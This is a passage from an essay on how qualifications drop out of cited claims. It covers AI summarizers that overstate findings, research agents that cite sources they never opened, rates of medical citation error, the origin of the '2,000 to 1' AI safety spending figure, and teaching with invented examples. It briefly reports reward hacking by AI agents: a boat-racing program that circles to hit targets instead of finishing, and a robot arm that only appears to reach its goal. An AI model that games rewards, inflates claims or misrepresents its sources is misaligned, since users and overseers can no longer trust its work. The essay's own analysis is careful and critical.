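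Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the systems with experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries, which they describe as "nearly five times more likely". But a ratio of odds can be much larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. In an invented example where 40 percent of the experts' summaries generalized, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the AI summaries, which is a probability of 76 percent, so they would be less than twice as likely to generalize.

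Peters and Chin-Yee use "overgeneralization" to mean a conclusion broader than the source's, and they did not check whether such conclusions were true. Peters's own university, Utrecht, missed this distinction when it announced, in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. This is a fair point about a change of tense, which may mislead nobody, but broad wording can affect what the public believes. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople considered statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did.

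Newer models still have the problem. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, the rewording changed the expressed certainty in about 12 to 75 percent of cases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. One small Claude model raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences the first time it paraphrased them. It then paraphrased its own output repeatedly, and by the fifth version the share was 40 percent. Another AI model judged the certainty, but its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than the average rater's did.

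*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) tested systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

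| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four sets of tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–68% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals in the 2025 study, scored in the middle here. The task was different because a report has to reconcile many sources. We can't tell from the scores whether human reviewers would have done better. Like human authors, the systems also cite sources without reading them, and Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. An AI that relies on abstracts may be overconfident in the findings, because *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger from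 the abstract than from the discussion.

Models do better when they answer specific questions about a paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers. But in about nine answers out of ten, both left out something the experts had included, and an omission is enough to remove a qualification from a summary.

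### Advocacy or brevity?

Folk facts may spread because they help people persuade others. This explanation fits the AI Impacts survey, because Harris and Raskin used the only question about catastrophe whose median answer was 10 percent. The survey's median for an extremely good outcome was also 10 percent and could have been stated just as briefly, but it would have been no use in a warning. The explanation also fits medicine, where citations of Porter and Jick rose after OxyContin went on sale.

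Advocacy explains other cases badly. Teachers have nothing to gain from convincing students that the Army once photographed tanks in the wrong weather. The numerical mistakes also go in both directions, whereas mistakes made to support a cause would be more consistent. Tegmark and his students overstated Compton's limit, The Guardian understated it, and The New Atlantis greatly understated the risk that Salamon's inputs implied.

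Losing these qualifications nearly always made the claims stronger, but this is weak evidence that the writers wanted to persuade anybody. A qualification limits a claim, so removing one makes the claim stronger even if the writer only needed to save space.

A rival explanation is that short, vivid claims spread best. Stern's number is a rough test of this, because it was in print for ten years before newspapers took it up. Neither the number nor its source had changed, but somebody had made the number more vivid by comparing it with car crashes. However, the comparison also made it more useful to people who wanted governments to do more about catastrophes, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The vividness explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any claim that has spread will look vivid afterwards. The theorem is a partial exception, because its title is short but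 "optimal policies" is not a very vivid phrase.

Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the process. Lack of space explains why "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is dropped, and a speaker's aims help explain why they brought up that survey question.

### Claims that reassure

Seven of the ten claims in the table make a danger sound larger or more certain than the source does. Folk facts can also reassure people, as did the claim that opioids rarely cause addiction, which may be the most consequential folk fact in this account. The story of Compton's calculation is reassuring too, because it describes scientists who measured a terrible risk and found it tiny. Sundin's 4 percent gave readers a bad reason to dismiss the AI Impacts survey, and newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his forecast.

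The table covers claims from writing about AI risk, most of which warns of danger, so the seven cases don't show that people who worry about AI are more careless than people who don't. A collection drawn from companies' assurances about their products might lean the other way.

### The claims that nobody checked

All eight cases are known because somebody became suspicious and looked for the source. Suppose writers repeat 1,000 claims and 20 of them are folk facts. If critics investigate the 30 that look most doubtful and find only 10 of the 20, a third of the claims they checked will be folk facts, although only 2 percent of all the claims are. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't use the eight cases to estimate how common the error is.

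Some researchers have gone through a whole literature and counted the careful citations as well as the careless ones, as Leung and colleagues did for Porter and Jick's letter and Puy and colleagues did for irrigation. But they chose these literatures because they already suspected a problem. To estimate how often qualifications disappear in AI safety, somebody would have to draw claims at random from the field's papers and posts and trace each one to its source, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

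## Citing and publishing so that the qualifications survive

Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of citations in AI safety, but medical researchers have done this for their own journals since the 1980s. They pick references from published articles, look up each source, and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. They use "quotation" to mean any claim that an author attributes to a source, even a reworded one.

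### How often citations are wrong

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 of these studies, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) added 18 more. In both reviews, a major error means the source does not support the claim at all. For example, some authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without overturning the claim, such as citing a paper for "42 patients" when it described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

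| | 2015 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| All errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The two reviews differ because they divided by different totals; authors don't seem to have become more careful. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. Suppose an article has 100 references, cites them 156 times in all, and gets 25 of those citations wrong. That is 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16 percent of citations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies by the new method, the rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) had already pointed out that earlier reviews often reported errors per reference as if they were a percentage of citations, and put the true rate at 14.5 percent. Writing that a quarter of medical citations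 are wrong therefore also drops a qualification, that the figure counts errors per reference.

About one quotation in six is therefore wrong, and one in twelve has no support in its source. Results vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent, and Baethge and Jergas advise against relying on the exact averages. They left out studies that tracked citations of a single paper, such as Leung and colleagues' study of the letter on addiction. Their averages are therefore a better guide to ordinary practice than those studies, though only in medicine.

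The error rate has stayed flat for forty years, even though experts repeatedly told authors to read what they cite and editors to check samples, so advice alone has evidently not been enough. An author can't make other people read more carefully, but can write so that the qualification is harder to lose.

### What caveats cost

Some authors leave out caveats because they fear losing the public's attention. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it gave stronger advice than the paper, made a stronger claim about causes, or applied animal research more directly to people. According to the 2019 replication study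 of the same name, a third or more of the releases were exaggerated, and these tended to produce exaggerated news. But exaggerated releases were no more likely than others to get into the news.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined how journalists treated caveats in journals' press releases. Journalists were no less likely to cover a release that contained a caveat, and were much more likely to include one in their stories. The study was observational, so cautious press officers may also have had more newsworthy studies to announce. Still, the result does not support the fear that caveats reduce coverage.

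Press officers can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer exaggerated claims about causes after the original research on health news, though that research may not have caused the drop.

Authors may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. Some participants read a number alone, while others also saw a range or a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. Ranges had only a minor effect on trust, and most of the loss came from the verbal statements. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr et al., 2023) found similar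 results with 10,519 people and statistics about COVID-19. A range slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

People react to ranges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as the opposite. The experiments measured what people thought when they read a range, not whether they kept it when they repeated the number. Authors writing about irrigation, for example, had turned "40 to 45 percent" into 40. Giving a range is still worthwhile because it has little downside and the range sometimes survives when others repeat the number.

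### Debunkings cited as support

Publishing a correction can add to a folk fact's list of references. For *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (2019), Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed.

| Critique | Articles that affirm the effect | Neutral | Articles that reject it | Articles that cite the critique as support |
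|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul (1978) | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones (1992) | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix (2000) | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |

Of the 613 articles, 404 (66 percent) cited a critique of the effect as if it supported the effect. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many of the authors had either not read the critique or not understood it. Most of these articles mentioned the effect only in passing, as something a study had to guard against, and cited a critique there.

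These counts leave out researchers whom the critique convinces. They will probably stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect, and so have no reason to cite anything about it. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that such readers could be the majority. Their suggestion that the critiques may have increased published endorsements is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers who cited a critique while endorsing the effect might also have endorsed it anyway and cited something else.

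Jones's *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* and Wickström and Bendix's paper both have questions as titles. Neither title tells readers what the paper concluded, so someone looking for a reference on the effect could find either one promising. Branwen's page on the tank story has "Urban Legend" in its title, which makes it hard to cite as evidence that the event happened. Nobody has tested whether titles that state the conclusion prevent mistaken citations, but they take no extra work to write.

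### Practices from AI safety forums

Writers on LessWrong and similar forums have developed several habits for keeping doubts attached to claims. Little direct evidence exists on whether these habits work, so the arguments for and against them rest mostly on related research and on what happened to particular claims.

Many authors begin a post with an "epistemic status", a line stating how confident they are or how much work they did. It helps people who read the whole post more than people who see one sentence quoted elsewhere without that line. It also resembles the general warnings that made no clear difference in Ye and colleagues' review, so it is useful alongside qualified sentences but a poor replacement for them.

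Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, recommended in his guide *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) that authors open with a summary and state how confident they are in each major claim. He also asked them to explain what kind of support they have for each one, such as a study they read closely or a conversation with an expert. Such openness let titotal find mistakes in the AI 2027 forecasts, but it didn't stop newspapers from misreporting the dates.

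Another habit is to check a sample of a book's claims before trusting the rest. The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand has published a series of these "epistemic spot checks". How much a check can reveal depends on its size. If a share e of a book's claims have no support in their sources, the chance of finding at least one of them among n claims picked at random is

chance = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.08, the medical rate for major errors, checking ten claims gives a 57 percent chance of finding a bad one, and checking 20 gives 81 percent. Ten good results in a row are less reassuring than they seem, because they would still happen 5 percent of the time in a book where 26 percent of the claims were bad. Picking claims at random also matters, because authors probably take the most care over their most prominent ones.

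Dated correction notes have the best supporting evidence, though it comes from science journals. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants rated their belief in a finding that later evidence contradicted. Their average rating was 78.9 when the contrary evidence appeared in a different journal and the original authors had not acknowledged it. It was 50.3 if only the journal was the same, 41.6 if only the authors' acknowledgment was added, and 16.4 if both were true. An author who admits a mistake on the original page comes closest to this last case.

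Unlike the participants, however, readers of a copy may not know about the contrary evidence. Blogs still carry the uncorrected text of The Atlantic's article about extinction and car crashes. Forum posts have copies too. For example, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a summary of Charles Jones's paper on spending, is on both the Effective Altruism Forum and an independent mirror site. If the author corrects one page, someone has to check that the correction also appears on the other.

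Revised preprints avoid part of this problem, because the older versions stay available for comparison. This helps readers who look, but not people who rely on a saved copy, as happened with Turner and colleagues' theorem. Authors also may not recheck everything when they post a new version. For example, a mistake about Compton's limit remained in the revised version of Engels and colleagues' paper.

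### Tracing "2,000 to 1"

In 2026 a claim spread that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by 2,000 to 1. Tracing the claim takes an hour or two and shows what a careful writer can do when no earlier source can be found.

The first step is to copy down an early version of the claim word for word. In March 2026 Tristan Harris, who had earlier popularized the claim about half of AI researchers, offered "precise numbers" on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said that Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, "did an analysis" and found "about a 2000 to one gap" between money for making AI more powerful and money for making it "safe or understandable".

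The next step is to compare the number with whatever else the speaker said. Harris went on to mention a study that put a year's spending by the main AI safety organizations at about $155 million, and said he believed companies spend that much in a single day. This makes the ratio 365 to 1. For a ratio of 2,000 to 1, the companies would have to spend $310 billion a year. Both ratios could be right if they cover different things, but Harris didn't explain what either one covers.

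Later versions of the claim have already lost some of its qualifications. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of another interview with Harris, gives the ratio "according to Stuart Russell" without saying that Harris was reporting what Russell found. A second Shortform summary says that Russell "estimates" the gap. Summify's summary of Harris omits Russell and says that "only $1 is allocated to AI safety research" for every $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, the claim went from type 3 to type 4 within months.

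The next step is to look for the analysis itself. The podcast notes for The Great Simplification's *Ending the AI Arms Race* list Russell's textbook and an item labelled "Funding gap between AI safety and AI capacity-building", which has no author or date. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that eight organizations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop human-level AI. He credited this figure to the investor Ian Hogarth and called it about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation "for the same period". According to FedScoop, he had spoken at a Senate hearing that July of roughly $10 billion a month, and also of ten times the Foundation's budget. He asked how to direct that money towards safety, but he compared it with a science budget. Neither source contains a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

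Other versions give several different ratios, two of them credited to Russell. The EA Crux Project, a website that compiles facts about AI risk, attributes 10,000 to 1 to him in *Safety Research & Resources*. It compares more than $100 billion of company spending with about $10 million of public money for safety research. But the same page lists $10 million for the American AI safety institute alone and $100 million for the British one. Its own estimate of all safety funding, $250 to $400 million, would make the ratio between 250 and 400 to 1. The page rates the quality of data on spending ratios as "Low", but this rating appears much further down than the headline figure.

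| Source | Ratio | What it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, a 2017 forum discussion | About 100 to 1 | AI safety research |
| EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* | 100 to 1 or 150 to 1 | $700 million to $1.25 billion a year |
| Harris, quoted by DLD News | 1,000 to 1 | Making AI safe "or defending society" |
| Harris on The Great Simplification | 2,000 to 1 | Making AI "safe or understandable" |
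| EA Crux Project, crediting Russell | 10,000 to 1 | About $10 million of public money |

Most of this variation could come from how safety spending is defined. AI companies employ safety researchers but don't publish what they spend on them, so anyone who calculates a ratio has to guess that amount or leave it out. Some writers count staff instead. Olson found a large imbalance that way in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and called her figures "a rough estimate".

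Similar numbers may measure different things. The "3 OOMs" (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000) in Impatient_Longtermist's title is the gap between current safety spending and what Jones's model recommends, so citing it in support of Harris's ratio would be a mistake.

The claim can therefore be traced only as far as Harris's remark that Russell did an analysis. Russell may well have done one, in a talk or document that Harris didn't name. Until somebody finds it, nobody can say which year it covers or whose spending it includes. The direction of the claim is much better supported than the number, since even the lowest of these estimates has capability spending about a hundred times higher than safety spending.

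The last step is to rewrite the claim. Adding "according to Stuart Russell" would be wrong, because only Harris's word connects him to it. "According to Tristan Harris, who credits Stuart Russell, AI companies spend 2,000 times as much on capability as on safety" is accurate, but an editor can cut everything before the second comma and still have a complete sentence. The Atlantic lost an "if" in just this way. It is safer to build the sentence so that the number can't stand without its qualification:

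Tristan Harris's second-hand figure of 2,000 to 1 for spending on AI capability and safety comes without a published calculation.

A writer who wants to make the broader point doesn't need Harris at all:

Estimates of the ratio of AI capability spending to safety spending range from about 100 to 10,000, depending largely on what counts as safety.

Somebody could still shorten this to "up to 10,000 to 1", but they would have to rewrite the sentence instead of just trimming it.

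### Rules for everyday use

For authors:

- Decide which sentence people are most likely to quote, and put the qualification in the same clause as the number.
- Call an assumption an assumption. "Suggested" and "found" tell readers that there is evidence.
- Read the title, the pull-quotes and the chart captions on their own, and change any that would mislead someone who saw nothing else.
- Correct mistakes on the original page, with a date and both the old and new wording. Then write to the people who run the copies.

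For those who cite:

- Find the passage, table or survey question that supports the claim. Baethge and Jergas also advise against citing a study from its abstract alone.
- If you know a source only through somebody else, name that person as well.
- Place the reference directly after the claim it supports, so that readers don't attach it to the rest of the paragraph.
- Give the version number of a preprint, and look for a newer one before you publish.
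- When you can't find the origin of a claim, tell readers where the trail stopped.

For those who use AI tools to find or summarize sources:

- Open every page that the tool cites, because it may not have done so itself.
- Ask for the exact passage behind a claim, then search for those words in the original document.
- Ask narrow questions, such as how many people answered or what the authors assumed. Merely telling a model to be accurate made the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study worse.
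- Compare the final wording with the source and not with the previous draft, since a model can make a claim a little more certain each time it rewrites it.
- Use AI to look for citation errors, as Baethge and Jergas suggest editors consider doing, but check a sample of the citations it approves as well as the ones it flags.

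## Teaching with invented and simplified examples

Teachers often have to explain AI to people who have never trained a neural network, and an invented example can do this better than a true one. The story of Thomas Dietterich's classifier, which learned to recognize bubbles instead of insects, is true, but to follow it students need to know about specimen vials, preserving alcohol and saliency maps. To follow the tank story, they only need to know the difference between sunny and cloudy weather. Teaching with stories is also an old practice. The ancient Greeks used the *Iliad* to teach history, geography and morals, according to a Duke Today (2012) interview with the memory researcher Andrew Butler.

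Students may remember a teaching example as something that happened. If they never saw a source, they can't check the story, and they may repeat it for years. One of Branwen's correspondents still remembered hearing the tank story from a lecturer on a 1990 master's course.

### Does it matter whether the story is true?

Fraser (1998) thought it "doesn't really matter" whether the tank story is true, because it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. He was right about the mechanism, because students can understand it without knowing whether anybody ever made the mistake.

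But an invented story can't support his broader moral, that people can't tell whether a network is cheating. This one even undermines it, since somebody in the story works out how the network was cheating. Dietterich's true story also introduces students to the saliency map, a tool for catching the problem.

Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that people should stop telling the tank story, even as a "noble lie". A legend doesn't show students how common or serious dataset bias is. It also suggests that networks fail in obvious and funny ways, although some modern failures are much harder to notice. Adversarial examples, for instance, are inputs designed to fool networks that otherwise work perfectly. Branwen also fears that listeners will conclude that AI systems are toys that can't work in the real world.

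The objection about frequency applies to true stories too. People retell Dietterich's insect story because it is memorable, but it is a single case. A teacher who wants to show how much dataset bias matters needs measurements, such as Torralba and Efros's tests of classifiers trained on one image collection and run on another. Branwen's point about obvious failures is stronger, because the story students remember includes the Army discovering the mistake. We can only guess whether the story makes anyone complacent.

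Branwen also complains that the story draws attention to the lesser problem. Better photographs would have fixed the tank network, but better data can't help if designers reward the wrong thing, and a more capable system will then do the wrong thing more effectively. OpenAI has published real examples of this. In a boat-racing game, it rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course, and the program went round in circles hitting them instead of finishing the race. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived.

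Teachers should still check Branwen's suggestions before using them, because choosing the most entertaining one could replace one legend with another. One suggestion describes a NASA planning program whose best plan for a Mars mission was to kill two-thirds of the crew, and the only source given is a username. Another, about a program that identified pictures by where they were stored on a hard drive, comes from a forum comment.

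### How textbooks introduce the tanks

Three introductory books in Branwen's collection differ in whether they label the story a legend. Blay Whitby's guide to AI introduces it with "A famous AI urban myth may help to make this clearer", and Gordon Rugg's statistics book calls it "probably an urban legend". Null and Lobur's computing textbook presents it as a real military project.

Null and Lobur could have made their point without the military by writing, "Suppose that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days". Whitby's label is clear, but it comes before the story rather than in it, so a lecturer who copies only the story onto a slide will lose the label. He later writes that the older researchers were right to be suspicious, "as they were in this case", although the case may never have happened.

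These books are general introductions to AI, statistics and computing, so they can't show how courses on AI safety handle such stories.

### Learning false facts from fiction

Psychologists have studied whether people pick up false facts from stories they know are fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) describes experiments in which people read short stories that mention facts about the real world, then take a general-knowledge test. If a story wrongly says that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, for example, its readers are more likely to give that answer than people whose version left it out. Some even believe they knew the false fact before they read the story.

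Knowing the right answer beforehand does little to protect readers from errors in a story. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues found that participants repeated errors from stories when later asked questions they had already answered correctly, even those they had answered most confidently. The Conversation's *Writing's power to deceive* describes an experiment in which this happened two weeks after the first test, even though the researchers had told readers that the stories contained false information.

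Warnings also failed in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), by Marsh and Fazio. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting errors, didn't help either. Readers did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. But they still later repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) used broader claims, such as that seat belts don't save lives. One group of 28 students read a 19-page story containing eight true claims and eight false ones, did puzzles for seven and a half minutes, then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. A second group of 28 did the same but first received a pencil and instructions to correct any mistakes in the story.

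| What students did with the story | Wrong judgments after true claims | Wrong judgments after false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | 14.5% | 29.4% |
| Read and corrected it | 14.1% | 18.5% |

Another 28 students, who read an unrelated story, got 14.5 percent wrong. So the false claims doubled the number of mistakes, while the true ones made no difference.

Students in the second group corrected only about half of the false claims. They later misjudged 11 percent of those they had corrected and 26 percent of those they had missed. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the exercise, because students are more likely to correct a claim if they already know it's wrong. The groups were also small, and the difference between them was not statistically clear in every analysis. But after testing 96 more students, Rapp and colleagues concluded from the whole series that correcting a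 text while reading it substantially reduces mistakes. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites four studies in which checking the truth of statements made people less likely to absorb false ones.

### Texts that name the mistake

A refutation text states a common misconception, tells the reader that it is wrong, and explains what is right. A short one about the tanks might read:

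Neural networks can learn the wrong feature. One that was supposed to identify insects learned to recognize the bubbles around them. You may also have heard that an army's network learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, but nobody has found evidence that this happened.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with more than 10,000 participants. On average, refutation texts produced more accurate beliefs than ordinary texts by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader of the ordinary text to about the 64th percentile of that group. The results varied so much that in a new study the refutation text could plausibly do somewhat worse than the ordinary one or far better.

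Some researchers used to worry that repeating a misconception would make it more familiar and so more believable. Danielson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such backfire effects to be rare and small. Their own comparison is also reassuring, since texts that named the mistake worked better than texts that mostly left it out. However, refutations are meant for readers who already hold the misconception. If a class has never heard the tank story, the teacher can skip the refutation and start with the insect example.

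Telling people afterwards that a story was false can work too. In *Debriefing works*, about 1,500 people rated the truthfulness of invented news stories, learned that the stories were fake, and later rated some of them again along with new invented ones. The average rating was 28.9 the first time. At the follow-up, it was 18.9 for the repeated stories and 22.1 for the new ones. Most of the drop also appeared for the new stories, which nobody had corrected, so the participants may mainly have become more suspicious, which could make them doubt true stories as well.

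A correction can weaken people's belief in a story without leading them to reject it. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), part of a dispute over how to measure corrections, uses "debunking" to mean showing that a misconception is false, not just weakening belief in it. A student who goes from certain to fairly sure that the tank story is true may still tell it to the next class.

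### From trivia to AI

These experiments probably underestimate one difficulty of teaching about AI, because Rapp and colleagues chose claims that students could recognize as false. In a preliminary survey, people picked the correct version 92 percent of the time. Few students know anything about the Army's early neural networks, so they have to look up the tank story to correct it.

The research on refutation may not apply well to adults. *Debunking myths in medical education* notes that many of the studies involved adolescents and other young learners studying natural science. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts changed working teachers' mistaken beliefs about education. The effect disappeared within a month, and the teachers remained as willing as before to use methods based on those beliefs.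 Reading one refutation at the start of a course is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The experiments also measure only whether people absorb false facts. A student who wrongly believes the story about the Army's network may still have learned to check the backgrounds of training pictures, which is what the teacher wanted. The false belief does harm when the student cites the story as evidence that such failures happen, or happen often.

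### Choosing and labelling an example

A documented case is better than a legend when it is nearly as easy to explain, because students can also learn how the researchers noticed the problem and what they did next. If the researchers set up the failure on purpose, as with the wolves and huskies, students need to know that. In *Fake science*, people watched a staged demonstration of "reading" which hand held a coin, and afterwards believed more strongly that psychological techniques could reveal such things. A teacher who shows a class a rigged classifier should explain during the demonstration how it was rigged.

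If an example has to be invented, its numbers should look invented. An absurd setting is safer than a round number, since journalists quoted Stern's 0.1 percent even though it was round. A probability about dragons is hard to quote in a newspaper as a probability about AI. Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) found in *Amazing Stories* that people used less false information from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones, though they tested stories, not numbers.

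The label should be part of the example, because general warnings had little effect in the fiction experiments. "An imaginary company trains a network" is better than a disclaimer on the previous slide. Teachers needn't worry much that this will bore people. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave 1,742 people short stories labelled as based on true or fictional events, and the label made no difference to how they read.

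Students can also trace one claim to its source. History teachers already use a similar exercise, where students look for mistakes in popular films. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested it in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, one of the four studies cited by Arcos and colleagues. They had people study a text and then watch a film clip that contradicted it.

The wolf and husky story suits a first attempt because it is easy to trace to its source. Students can start from a retelling, find the original paper, and look for the sentence where the researchers say they trained the classifier badly on purpose. The tank story is a poor choice for a single lesson because people have searched for its source for years. But the exercise may teach students to trace claims without changing many beliefs. In the experiment with working teachers, adding information that discredited a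 misconception's origin did not make the refutation more effective.

### An expected-value example, rewritten

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A lecturer on AI risk might explain it like this:

> Advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. A research programme costing $2 billion would lower the chance to 9 percent. It would therefore save 80 million lives in expectation, at $25 each.

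The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the passage indicates that the lecturer made up the inputs. Any of the three sentences could leave the room as a fact, much as Salamon's eight lives per dollar did. A safer version teaches the same calculation:

Suppose a thousand people live on an imaginary island with a sleeping dragon. The dragon has a 20 percent chance of waking this year, and if it wakes it will eat everyone. For 100 sacks of turnips, a brass band will play lullabies that lower the chance to 15 percent. The expected number of islanders eaten falls from 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 to 0.15 × 1,000 = 150, so the band saves 50 islanders in expectation, at two sacks of turnips each. The dragon will eat either everyone or no one, but on 100 such islands it would wake on about 20 without bands and about 15 with them, so the bands would save about 5,000 islanders, or 50 per island. Now suppose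 the lullabies only lower the chance to 19 percent. How many sacks of turnips does it cost to save an islander? If the dragon were a real danger, which of these numbers could you look up, and which would you have to guess?

The answer to the first question is ten sacks. The second question prepares students for real risks, where the probabilities are usually the hardest numbers to find. But the dragon may make a serious danger seem silly.

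A teacher can deal with this by returning to AI afterwards and asking each student to guess how far the $2 billion programme would lower the risk. A student who guesses one percentage point will get $25 per life saved, and one who guesses a thousandth of a percentage point will get $25,000. When they compare answers, they will see that the cost per life saved depends on their guesses.
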